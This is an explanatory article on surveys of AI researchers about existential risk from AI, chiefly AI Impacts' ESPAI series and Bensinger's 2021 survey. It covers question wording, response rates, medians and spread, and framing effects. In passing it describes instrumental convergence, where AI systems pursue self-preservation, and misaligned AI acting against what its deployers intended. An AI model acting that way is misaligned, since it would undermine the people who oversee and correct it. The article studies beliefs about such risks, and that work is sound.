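# Surveys of AI researchers on existential risk and the difficulty of alignment

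## What the surveys ask and how to read their numbers

Since 2016, several groups have surveyed researchers on how likely advanced AI is to lead to a catastrophe for humanity. Some surveyed people who publish machine learning papers, while others surveyed the much smaller number who work on long-term risks from AI. Most asked for a probability, and the answers vary enormously from person to person.

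The longest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Newspapers covered the 2023 results in January 2024. Many headlines put researchers' odds of AI wiping out humanity at 5%, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounted. The respondents had answered a broader question, and 5% was the median of a very wide range of answers.

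### Alignment and catastrophe

Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to do what its developers or users intend, including when the system is highly capable. The usual worry is that developers can only train a system towards a target they can specify, and that the target leaves out things they care about. AI Impacts bases some of its survey questions on the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of this worry. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) quotes a summary of it: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". A person's difficulty belief is their view of how much work, time and skill it would take to solve this problem for highly capable AI. People who agree that the problem exists can still hold different difficulty beliefs.

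An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity's future could have been. Extinction is the simplest case, while disempowerment leaves people alive but without any lasting say over what happens. A "drastic loss of value" is broader still, because it is measured against the future people might have had, so even a future much better than the present could qualify. This made the question hard to answer for one respondent to a 2021 survey of specialists, who gave 20% as a compromise between a higher estimate that counted merely disappointing futures and a lower one that counted only ruined futures. Conversely, if humans permanently handed control to AI systems that shared their values, some people would call that disempowerment without much loss of value.

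AI Impacts asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), a reply to critics of the method, Grace explains that the project cares about any outcome that amounts to the end of humanity, even if some people survive it. Grace concedes that, with this wording, nobody can tell how much of a 5% answer is the probability of literal extinction. That share may be small, since some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments.

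### The questions behind the numbers

The five-outcome question is the only question about catastrophe that AI Impacts asks every respondent. It tells respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. (Full automation of labor, or FAOL, which appears in the questions about timing, means that machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.) Because the question assumes HLMI, someone who doubts that it will ever arrive can still assign a high probability to the worst outcome.

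The extinction questions come in three versions, and each respondent sees one. The general version covers AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment at any time. The loss-of-control version covers only cases that result from human inability to control advanced AI systems, and the 100-year version covers only the next 100 years. Because the general version includes everything in the other two, a consistent person would never give either of them a higher probability.

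In *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger (2021) asked specialists about lost value instead. For Q1, they estimated the chance that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical AI safety research. For Q2, they estimated the chance of the same loss because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

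*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked specialists to suppose that an AI catastrophe had already happened and to judge which of several scenarios had caused it. An answer of 15% means a 15% chance that the scenario caused the catastrophe, given that one happened. Someone who thinks a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening could give that answer, as could someone who thinks it has a 50% chance.

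### Who answers, and what they know

Researchers who publish on AI know how the systems work and have followed the field's progress. But they are not practised forecasters, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, and few have studied the risks. Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this more directly by asking 111 people, most of them academic AI researchers, to rate how well they knew various concepts. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with quite different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The safety researchers in the sample knew these ideas better but knew machine learning concepts such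 as Markov random fields slightly less well. The evidence for the second difference is weak because the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of whom came through a single fellowship programme.

Specialists in AI risk probably know the arguments for and against catastrophe in detail, but they are a self-selected group, because people who think the risk is negligible would seldom choose to work on it. Authors at the main machine learning conferences are also self-selected, though less strongly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists as one limit of expert surveys that they may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. The two groups overlap somewhat, since some safety researchers publish at those conferences.

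The table below lists the surveys in order of fieldwork. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first. The entry for the 2024 ESPAI comes from AI Impacts' summary page, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which gives no response rate. The last row is a University College London survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues designed it partly in opposition to the ESPAI. Instead of asking for probabilities, they asked respondents an open question about what one thing worried them most.

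| Fieldwork | Population | Respondents | Response rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | Authors at two machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, then called NIPS, and ICML) | 352 | 21% | Grace and colleagues |
| August 2020 | AI safety and governance researchers | 75 | 56% | Clarke and colleagues |
| May 2021 | People working on long-term AI risk | 44 | about 38% | Bensinger |
| June–August 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 17% | Grace and colleagues |
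| October 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 | 15% | Grace and colleagues |
| 2024 | Authors at top AI venues | 1,580 | – | AI Impacts |
| June–July 2024 | Authors of AI preprints | 4,260 | 7.6% or 4.3% | O’Donovan and colleagues |

The response rate is the share of invited people who answer, and it depends on who counts as having answered. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and report a rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 who started the survey. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. AI Impacts gives the rate as 4% when comparing that survey with its own.

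A low response rate biases a survey's results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't, for instance because worried people are keener to take part. This is called participation bias. AI Impacts tried to limit it by paying respondents and by saying in the invitation to its 2023 survey only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress". Specialist surveys have higher response rates, but they invite short lists of people at chosen organisations, and Bensinger warned that people's views may have affected whether they replied.

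AI Impacts also assigns question wordings at random, so a gap between the answers of two large groups that saw different versions most likely comes from the wording. If the versions ask about the same thing, or nearly so, the gap is a framing effect. Random assignment also explains why only 1,321 of the 2,778 people who took the 2023 survey answered the general extinction question. Nearly all the others received one of the other two versions, but some critics mistakenly thought they had skipped the question.

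### What a stated probability means

The numbers in these surveys are subjective probabilities, meaning that each expresses how strongly one person believes something will happen. Respondents can't base them on a count of past cases, as an insurer can with house fires, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes. A respondent who says 20% claims to be as confident of the catastrophe as of drawing the one red ball at random from a bag of five.

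Many people who give such estimates have little confidence in them. Clarke and colleagues asked the specialists they surveyed to rate their confidence in their own estimates from 0, meaning they had picked answers at random, to 6, meaning they were as certain as they would be about the odds for a fair die. The median rating was 2.

O'Donovan and colleagues think it is a mistake to ask AI researchers for a probability of extinction. In their view, doing so treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are, and leaves them no room to describe the risks in their own terms. Grace replies in the *FAQ* that people used to claim nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and that even rough guesses are enough to refute this. Policy also rests on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone writes them down.

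The objection is strongest against reading 5% as a forecast, and Grace also warns against treating the figures as reliable forecasts. It is weaker against using them as evidence of what researchers believe, although a number alone is a poor guide to their reasons.

### Averages and spread

Suppose ten people give these probabilities, in percent: 1, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 90.

The median is the middle answer. With ten answers it lies halfway between the fifth and the sixth, so here it is 5. The mean is the sum divided by the number of people, 150/10 = 15. It is three times the median, and eight of the ten people gave an answer below it. The answer of 90 accounts for most of the difference. Answers to questions about catastrophe are often skewed this way, because nobody can answer below zero and a few people answer very high. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*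 (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the general extinction question of 2023.

Two further figures measure dispersion, meaning how far individual answers lie from one another. The interquartile range covers the middle half of the answers. The median of the lower five is 2 and the median of the upper five is 10, so the interquartile range runs from 2 to 10, a width of 8 points. (Statistical software places the quartiles by slightly different rules, which hardly matters in a large sample.) The mean absolute deviation is the average distance from the mean. For n answers x₁ to xₙ with mean m, it is

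(|x₁ − m| + |x₂ − m| + … + |xₙ − m|) / n.

In the example, the distances from 15 are 14, 13, 13, 10, 10, 10, 5, 5, 5 and 75. They add up to 160, so the mean absolute deviation is 16 points.

If the last person says 20 instead of 90, the median stays at 5 and the interquartile range stays at 2 to 10, but the mean drops to 8 and the mean absolute deviation to 5.6. The median alone therefore doesn't show how alarmed the most worried respondents are, and a few very high answers can make the mean look like the general opinion when it is reported alone.

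### Camps and difficulty

None of these figures shows whether a wide spread of answers comes from camps or from scattered individuals. A camp here is a group whose members share a cluster of beliefs about AI risk, and often an employer or a research tradition. If five people answer 20% and five answer 60%, the mean and median are both 40%, which nobody answered, and the mean absolute deviation is 20 percentage points. Ten people who answer 4, 12, 20, 28, 36, 44, 52, 60, 68 and 76% produce the same mean, median and deviation, but their answers are evenly spaced rather than grouped.

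Clarke and colleagues note that if their respondents had formed six equal camps, each putting 100% on its own scenario, the mean absolute deviation for every scenario would have been about 28 points. A smaller figure rules out division that complete, but does not rule out looser camps. Finding those requires knowing who gave which answer, where they work and what else they believe. Do the answers to the risk surveys come from such camps, or from individuals who each hold different views?

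A risk estimate alone, whether 2% or 50%, also doesn't show how hard the respondent thinks alignment is. Someone who says 50% may think alignment is very hard, or may think the technical problem is manageable but that the companies building AI won't bother to apply the solution.

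## The 2016 survey of machine learning authors

Most questions in the first ESPAI asked when machines would be able to do particular tasks or jobs. None asked about the probability of human extinction. The survey's best-known result on risk, a median probability of 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome, comes from a single question in the middle of the questionnaire.

### Sample and design

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. They set out to survey everyone who had published at the 2015 NIPS or ICML conferences. They contacted 1,634 of them, and 352 replied. Most respondents (82%) worked in academia. The questionnaire took about 12 minutes, and every tenth person who completed it received $250.

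Each respondent saw only some of the questions. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that the questionnaire had seven parts, some with two or three alternative versions. In the first part, most people received questions about HLMI, and the rest received questions about a series of occupations that ended with full automation of labor. Later, each person estimated when AI would manage four tasks, drawn at random from a list of 32 that included folding laundry and writing a high-school essay. Dividing the questions this way let the researchers cover many topics in a short survey, but it made some samples small. They received 259 responses on the timing of HLMI and only 97 on full automation.

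To check for participation bias, Grace and colleagues compared the respondents with 399 randomly chosen authors who had not replied. The respondents had fewer citations on average (about 2,700 against 4,500) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1). These differences probably had little effect on the timing results, because neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The comparison used public information such as university web pages, so it couldn't show whether non-respondents were more or less worried about AI.

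### Outcomes and safety research

The five-outcome question asks how positive or negative the overall impact of HLMI on humanity will be "in the long run". The table gives the wording of each outcome and the median probability respondents assigned to it.

| Outcome, as worded in the survey | Median answer in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% |
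| More or less neutral | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% |

The medians add up to only 80%, although each person's five answers had to total 100%, because the median for each outcome can come from a different respondent. The medians therefore do not describe any single respondent's view, but they do suggest that a typical respondent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones and still gave disaster some probability.

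The survey does not define "extremely bad" beyond the example of human extinction, so respondents could reasonably have counted a permanent worldwide dictatorship as well. In *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), AI Impacts found it notable that scientists would give a project they knew well a 5% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction, but allowed that the figure might be a misuse of small probabilities.

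Another question asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it already did. Grace and colleagues' 2025 paper reports that 49% of the 167 respondents wanted more (the 2017 paper gives 48%). About 41% wanted no change. The survey defined safety research broadly, as any AI research aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than improving what the systems can do. Its examples included making algorithms easier to interpret and studying how policy could spread the benefits of AI. A respondent could therefore want more safety research without being worried about extinction.

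Some respondents instead read Stuart Russell's argument about systems that deliver exactly what people ask for, and rated how important, urgent and hard this problem was. About 70% called it at least moderately important, but 63% thought that working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI. Respondents may have considered the problem real but distant, since many expected HLMI to be decades away.

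### Tasks and jobs

To turn individual answers into a single date, Grace and colleagues collected three points from each person, such as a 10% chance of HLMI within 15 years, 50% within 40 years and 90% within 100 years. They fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to the three points, which gave that person's probability of HLMI by any future year. They then averaged everyone's curves, and the average reached 50% in 2061.

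Respondents differed widely around this average. The average curve reached 50% after 30 years for those who had been undergraduates in Asia and after 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. Many seem not to have realised how much they differed, since more than half of those asked thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist.

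Respondents asked about full automation of labor gave much later dates. Their average curve reached 50% only in 2136, 75 years later than for HLMI. This is odd, because if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people can, they can also do every task that makes up a surgeon's or a shop assistant's job. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, and it might even come earlier, since HLMI also requires machines to do tasks that aren't part of any job. Respondents also put the automation of a single occupation, "AI researcher", later than HLMI, with a median of 50 years away compared with 40.

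The gap has appeared again in later surveys. The table gives the years in which the average curves reached 10% and 50%.

| Survey | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2017 paper put full automation 122 years away, which would be 2138 counting from 2016. AI Impacts titled its summary of the 2024 survey "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", but gives no dates in it.

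Chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap this large in three surveys, the last of which had 1,714 answers on HLMI and 774 on full automation. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes it, and they list several possibilities:

- Respondents may not think of an occupation as a bundle of tasks, so that for them the two questions concern different events.
- Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". People who answered about full automation may have allowed for wars or other setbacks.
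- The full automation question comes at the end of a series. Respondents first give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for a job they expect to be among the last that machines could take over. Thinking about specific jobs may change their overall expectations.
- Respondents may picture physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks.
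- They may be estimating when employers would actually replace their workers, although the question tells them to consider only whether machines could do the work.

Some of these explanations fit the answers better than others. Expected disruption could explain a 70-year gap on its own only if respondents thought a long interruption of science was very likely. The idea about physical work is hard to reconcile with the jobs that people named in 2023 as among the last to be automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical occupations, followed by the sciences, and neither involves much manual labour.

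The order of the questions looks like a more promising explanation. In 2016, respondents' median estimate was 100 years until machines had an even chance of doing the hard job each respondent had just named. The median for full automation, the next question, was 90 years. Full automation includes the hard job, so it should not come sooner. The slightly earlier estimate suggests that people were still thinking about that job when they answered.

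Random assignment shows that something in the questions produced the gap, but the surveys can't show which part, because the two sets of questions differ in their definitions, instructions and order. AI Impacts could find out by asking some people about full automation without the series of jobs, and others with the instruction about disruption added.

A third way of estimating the date gives results much closer to those of the HLMI question. Respondents say how long they have worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance it has covered in that time. If an area covered 40% of the distance in eight years, the remaining 60% would take another twelve at the same pace. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation. The full automation figure is the outlier, but it isn't necessarily wrong. The projection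 assumes a constant pace and covers only one area per person, so it could easily miss any obstacles people have in mind when they think about whole jobs.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the gap as a weakness of expert surveys, but it wrongly defines HLMI as machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. That definition comes from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and Grace and colleagues deliberately chose a more demanding one. The gap would be much less puzzling under the earlier definition, because machines could do most jobs long before they could do all of them.

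### Years and probabilities

The other experiment changed only the form of the answer. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and named the number of years until they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half received fixed years, and gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. (The last figure should have been 50, as in the other timing questions, but AI Impacts kept the mistake in later surveys so that the results would stay comparable.)

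Answers to both versions are points on the same curve, so a group that thinks there is an even chance of HLMI within 40 years should answer 50% when asked how likely HLMI is within 40 years. In 2016, the median answer to the fixed-probabilities question was 40 years for a 50% chance, but respondents who were asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of only 30%. The fixed-years version also made progress look slower for most of the tasks and occupations in the survey.

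The effect persisted in 2022 and 2023. In 2023, respondents who were given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away (2040), and those who were given fixed years put it 34 years away (2057). The published date of 2047 combines the two groups with equal weight, because Grace and colleagues don't know which version produces more accurate forecasts. The 17-year gap between the groups is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in that period.

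This may be partly because the fixed-years version makes it easy to dismiss an event. People asked to name the year by which an event has a 10% chance of happening will usually name one, but if asked for its chance within ten years, they can write 0%. Many did so for full automation in 2016, when the median answer was 0% for the next 10 years and 0.01% for the next 20. For HLMI, the median for the next 20 years was 10%.

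### How far to trust a single number

Grace and colleagues argue that when apparently unimportant changes to a question produce large changes in the answers, even the average answer to any one version is probably not an accurate guide. A reader who sees only "2047" or only "2116" cannot tell that the same survey also produced the other date. It is sensible to report both dates and treat the gap between them as part of the uncertainty, in addition to the disagreement between individuals.

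Comparisons over time are more reliable, provided the wording stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for HLMI and full automation both moved earlier, so both questions suggest that researchers came to expect faster progress. Between 2016 and 2022, the conclusion depends on the question, because the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the full automation date moved 28 years later. Some of that movement may be noise, since the full automation question had only 97 responses in 2016 and 202 in 2022.

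In 2017, the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked AI experts an almost identical question about HLMI. Their median date for a 50% chance was 2061, close to the 2057 that the 2016 respondents gave. Grace and colleagues took this as a sign that their result would hold for experts outside machine learning. The agreement is good evidence that different groups of researchers answer the same question in similar ways, but it is weaker evidence for the dates themselves, because both groups might have answered very differently if the question had been about jobs.

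*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* used a Brier score to check the short-term forecasts that had come due. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Perfect forecasts score 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The researchers did slightly better than that, scoring 0.21. The score had been 0.19 before the post's author changed their mind about two milestones, which involved StarCraft and AI systems explaining their moves in games. The score doesn't test the forecasts for HLMI, which is a much harder and more distant event.

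Everyone who answered the five-outcome question in 2016 saw the same wording, so the survey could not show whether a different version would have changed the 5% figure for extremely bad outcomes to 1% or 15%. The timing experiments give a reason to want a second version of the question, but they don't prove that the 5% figure was equally sensitive to wording, since people may react differently when they estimate a date than when they divide up 100%.

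One also can't calculate a probability of extinction from the answers. The question assumed that HLMI would exist, so a respondent who thought HLMI had a 60% chance of ever existing and answered 5% was committed only to a 3% chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. Some unknown part of that 3% would be for disasters other than extinction. The respondent might also have feared a catastrophe from less capable AI, which the question didn't cover. AI Impacts first asked directly about extinction or similar disempowerment in 2022.

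## The 2021 survey of researchers working on long-term AI risk

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does alignment research, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. Their median answers to the two questions were 20% and 30%, but individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%.

### The argument behind the survey

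The survey grew out of a disagreement over a much lower estimate. Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (April 2021) put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. Bensinger objected in the comments that this meant being 95% confident that the catastrophe wouldn't happen, which seemed to him far too confident.

He also complained more broadly that people who write about AI risk tend to publish low estimates, partly because high ones sound alarmist. One of his examples was 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, which in 2017 had put the risk of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years at 1% to 10%. After corresponding with researchers that year, Bensinger had concluded that most specialists were more worried than this. He had predicted that at least 80% of the AI safety researchers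 at five organisations would put the chance above 10% that the future will permanently lose much of its value because researchers fail to solve some technical safety problem.

Carlsmith replied that this did not fit his own evidence about safety researchers outside MIRI and that he would like to see more public data. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, asked whether Bensinger wanted to bet on the prediction. The two began to discuss it by email, and Bensinger ran the survey within days.

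### Who received the questions

Bensinger originally planned to survey only technical safety researchers and to ask them only Q1. Shah suggested including the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy and people who work on strategy and forecasting. Another researcher, Carl Shulman, proposed adding something like Q2.

Bensinger wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. At the other organisations, including the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, a representative passed the survey on to colleagues who were researching long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work before. Respondents could leave out their affiliation, and 17 did.

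| Affiliation given | How the survey reached people there | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| FHI | Through a representative | 10 |
| OpenAI | Through a representative, in a Slack channel of 85 people | 6 |
| MIRI | Directly | 5 |
| Open Philanthropy | Through a representative | 4 |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | Through a representative | 2 |
| DeepMind | Through a representative | 0 |
| None given | – | 17 |

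Nobody knows exactly how many people received the survey. CHAI's representative gave a number from memory that could be off by one or two. FHI's representative deliberately sent the survey to a broad group, perhaps five to eight of whom didn't really fit the description. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes posted it in the Slack channel, told people to reply only if they met the description, and then guessed how many people met it. The response rate would be 42% instead of 38% if the true total were 105, and 34% if it were 130. An error of that size matters much less than which people chose to reply.

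The survey stayed open for 23 days, and some people received it two weeks later than others. The delay seems to have made little difference, because both groups replied at almost the same rate.

### What each question covers

Both questions concern a future whose "overall value" is "drastically less than it could have been". In Q1 the cause is "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and in Q2 it is AI systems not doing what their deployers wanted.

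"Enough" is vague, so Bensinger added notes to clarify it. They define the research as good technical work on making the long-run effects of very capable AI dependably good. Respondents were to compare the actual future with that of a world that puts a huge effort into this research but is otherwise as similar as possible. In the notes' example, a technology for running human minds on computers lets 10,000 top researchers, well managed and well coordinated, work on technical safety for 200 subjective years, well before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). The technology is assumed to change nothing else about the world. The notes exclude a more demanding comparison, with a world in which God hands humanity the perfect program.

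That is two million researcher-years of work, so Q1 concerns the losses that even this much research would avoid. Q2 covers losses from misaligned AI whether or not research could have prevented them. To see how the answers relate, it helps to give letters to three probabilities:

- a is the probability of a drastic loss that comes from misaligned AI and that the huge research effort would have prevented.
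- b is the probability of a drastic loss that comes from misaligned AI and that even this effort would not have prevented, for instance because companies ignored the solution.
- c is the probability of a drastic loss that has some other cause but that the research effort would still have prevented, for instance by making AI systems harder to misuse.

A consistent person's answer to Q1 is then a + c, and their answer to Q2 is a + b. Subtracting one from the other gives

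Q2 − Q1 = b − c.

A person should therefore give a higher answer to Q2 than to Q1 if they think misalignment that research can't prevent (b) is more likely than other disasters that research can prevent (c), and a lower one if they think the reverse. Someone can give equal answers without thinking research would prevent every loss from misalignment, because b and c could be large but equal. When Q2 is higher, the gap between the answers is the minimum for b, so someone who answers 20% to Q1 and 90% to Q2 must put b at 70% or more.

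Bensinger kept both questions because he expected that some people might see a serious risk of misalignment even after a huge research effort. Q1 alone would be misleading. Someone who is sure that alignment is impossible and that companies will build highly capable AI anyway could answer close to zero on Q1, because no amount of research would help, but their answer to Q2 should be close to 100%. Someone who expects alignment to be easy could give the same low answer to Q1.

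### The answers

Bensinger published the answers in an anonymised spreadsheet. One person gave only ranges, 10–50% for Q1 and 10–90% for Q2, so the figures below cover the other 43.

| | Q1 (too little research) | Q2 (misaligned AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30% | 40% |
| Median | 20% | 30% |
| Interquartile range | 10–50% | 15–63% |
| Mean absolute deviation | 23 points | 25 points |
| Lowest and highest answer | 1.9% and 98% | 2% and 98% |

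A technical safety researcher at OpenAI gave the lowest pair of answers, 1.9% and 2%. The researcher added that they gave humanity about a 94% chance of building AGI, so their low answers did not come from doubting that it would be built. A respondent at MIRI gave answers among the highest, 98% and 96%.

Most respondents gave the same or similar answers to Q1 and Q2. Just over half (22) gave 30% or less to both questions, and nine gave 60% or more to both. Another six gave at most 30% for Q1 but at least 50% for Q2. Twelve respondents answered Q2 at least 20 points higher than Q1, while five answered Q1 higher, none by more than ten points. Many respondents therefore worried about misalignment that research alone would not prevent, but few seem to have thought that technical research would avert many other disasters.

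Nobody answered Q1 with a number between 30% and 48%. This gap is weak evidence that the respondents form two groups, because a gap can easily appear by chance with 43 people, and the answers to Q2 have no similar gap in the middle.

The survey also asked whether people had done a lot of technical safety research, or a lot of research on AI governance or strategy. The 26 who ticked only the technical box gave higher answers than the 10 who ticked only the governance or strategy box.

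| | Respondents | Q1 mean | Q1 median | Q2 mean | Q2 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety only | 26 | 34% | 22.5% | 42% | 35% |
| Governance or strategy only | 10 | 19% | 12% | 32% | 16.5% |

(Six people ticked neither box and two ticked both.) The difference is hard to interpret. Four of the technical researchers named MIRI, whose staff gave much higher answers than people elsewhere, and without them the technical means fall to 28% and 36%. Among the ten strategy researchers, one person who answered 80% and 95% raises the group's mean by about seven points on each question. The technical researchers' answers to Q1 also ranged from 1.9% to 96%, a far wider spread than the gap between the two groups' means.

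### Different readings of the same words

Respondents' optional comments explaining their answers suggest that part of the spread comes from how people understood the questions. Two technical researchers gave similar answers to Q2 (66% and 63%) but very different answers to Q1 (26% and 68%).

The researcher who answered 26% gave three reasons for the gap: whoever builds the system may apply the solution poorly or not at all; aligned systems may always be less capable, in which case competition would lead to disaster; or alignment may be impossible. The researcher who answered 68% was unsure whether Q1 covered failures to apply safety research, and decided to include cases where some people do enough research but others don't know about it, don't care, or apply it wrongly. The possibility that a company ignores a known solution therefore raises the second researcher's answer to Q1 but not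 the first's, so the two could expect much the same future and still give answers 42 points apart.

The notes seem to favour leaving such failures out of Q1. If the imagined research effort changes nothing else about the world, a company that would have ignored the solution still ignores it. But so little change is hard to imagine. A respondent who answered 25% and 30% argued that a civilisation willing to stop everything for such a project would also be willing to accept less competitive AI systems, and that this patience would remove most of the risk. Another thought a world with that much technical research would probably also have far more work on governance and ethics, and didn't know how to account for it.

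The respondent with the largest gap between their two answers gave 20% and 90%. They thought technical research was necessary but not sufficient, because humanity would need a major effort on a much broader range of problems. Judged by the 20% alone, this person would seem to be one of the less worried respondents.

Some of the five respondents who gave a higher probability for Q1 than for Q2 explained why. One, who answered 73% and 70%, was thinking of dangers from AI other than misalignment that also have technical solutions. Another, who answered 10% and 5%, reasoned that a massive research effort could find technical ways to fix coordination failures, and that this might prevent even a nuclear war or severe climate change. This respondent had little idea what probability to give to that.

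Four respondents said what they would have answered under a different reading.

| Answers to Q1 and Q2 | Reading the respondent used | Alternative reading | Answer under the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15%, 30% | The 10,000 researchers hand over a blueprint, which the builders of AGI may not follow | The researchers build the first AGI themselves | Q1: about 30% |
| 10%, 50% | Q2 includes futures that fall short because AI never becomes capable enough | Q2 in a narrower sense, which leaves such futures out | Q2: about 15% |
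| 48%, 56% | AI systems do things that are bad for the future's value | AI systems depart from their deployers' wishes, even if those wishes were bad | Q2: about 38% |
| 98%, 96% | Q2 includes deployers who don't care what the system does but don't expect it to kill them | Q2 leaves these deployers out | Q2: about 85% |

The drop from 50% to 15% is larger than the gap between the median and lower quartile on Q2. Five people answered 50% to Q2, and at least one would have been among the less worried respondents if the question had been narrower.

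A reader of the results suspected that the very high answers came from people who had misread the questions as conditional. Someone could reasonably put the chance of a drastic loss at 95% if AI systems turn out to be misaligned, without expecting them to be misaligned. This probably doesn't explain the answer of 96%, because that respondent discussed whether careless deployers should count as having intended the result, which would hardly matter to someone who was assuming misalignment.

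Many respondents also had little faith in their numbers. One had spent about three minutes on them. The researcher who answered 68% and 63% said a few more hours of thought, or a change of mood, could easily move the answers by tens of percentage points. The person who gave ranges called the ranges a "conscientious semi-objection". They thought probabilities help people decide which problems to work on, but don't help people trying to solve one directly.

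The comments overrepresent the reasoning of respondents who gave high probabilities. Bensinger noticed that these respondents were much more likely to leave a substantive comment, but he didn't know why.

### How much loss is drastic?

Neither the questions nor the notes specify how much of the future's value must be lost for the loss to count as drastic. One respondent therefore gave an answer between those they would have given under two different interpretations. After the results came out, readers argued at length about where the threshold lay.

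One of them asked whether the loss was relative or absolute. If the future could contain an astronomical number of good lives, losing 0.1% of it would be an enormous absolute loss, even though the remaining future would still be 99.9% as good as it could have been. Bensinger replied that he had meant a large relative loss, and that the word "overall" and the survey's title, "Existential risk from AI", should have made this clear. He would not count losing one galaxy, but he would count losing 10% of all the galaxies humanity could reach.

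Others thought a 10% threshold was far too low. A future with 90% of the possible value could seem like a triumph, and some respondents might have taken "drastically less" to mean a loss of at least 30% or 50%. The philosopher Toby Ord uses a much higher threshold, since an existential catastrophe in his sense leaves very little of humanity's potential. Bensinger had partly copied Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, but after rereading Bostrom's work, he concluded that Bostrom's view was closer to Ord's than to his own. Bensinger still preferred a low threshold because he couldn't see why anyone would want to distinguish a 90% loss from a 40% loss. But he was glad he hadn't put his definition in the survey, since respondents had probably used something closer to the usual one.

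The threshold for a drastic loss matters only for people who think partial losses are fairly likely. Suppose a respondent sees a 10% chance that misaligned AI destroys nearly all of the future's value, a 30% chance that it destroys about a third, and a 60% chance of no serious loss. This person should answer 40% if a loss of 10% counts as drastic, but 10% if only a loss of 90% does. Someone who expects AI either to destroy nearly everything or to do no lasting damage would give the same answer in both cases.

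Bensinger left the term vague because he had this second kind of person in mind. He thought the exact threshold would matter little if a failure with AGI almost always means losing at least 98% of the future's value. But some respondents were clearly thinking about less extreme outcomes. One who answered 50% to Q2 counted futures in which AI satisfies people's preferences after shaping them into something arbitrary, so that humans who had reflected slightly differently would dislike the result. Bensinger agreed that he would probably include a number if he ran the survey again. Another suggestion was to ask what fraction of the future's value people expect to lose, which would make a threshold unnecessary.

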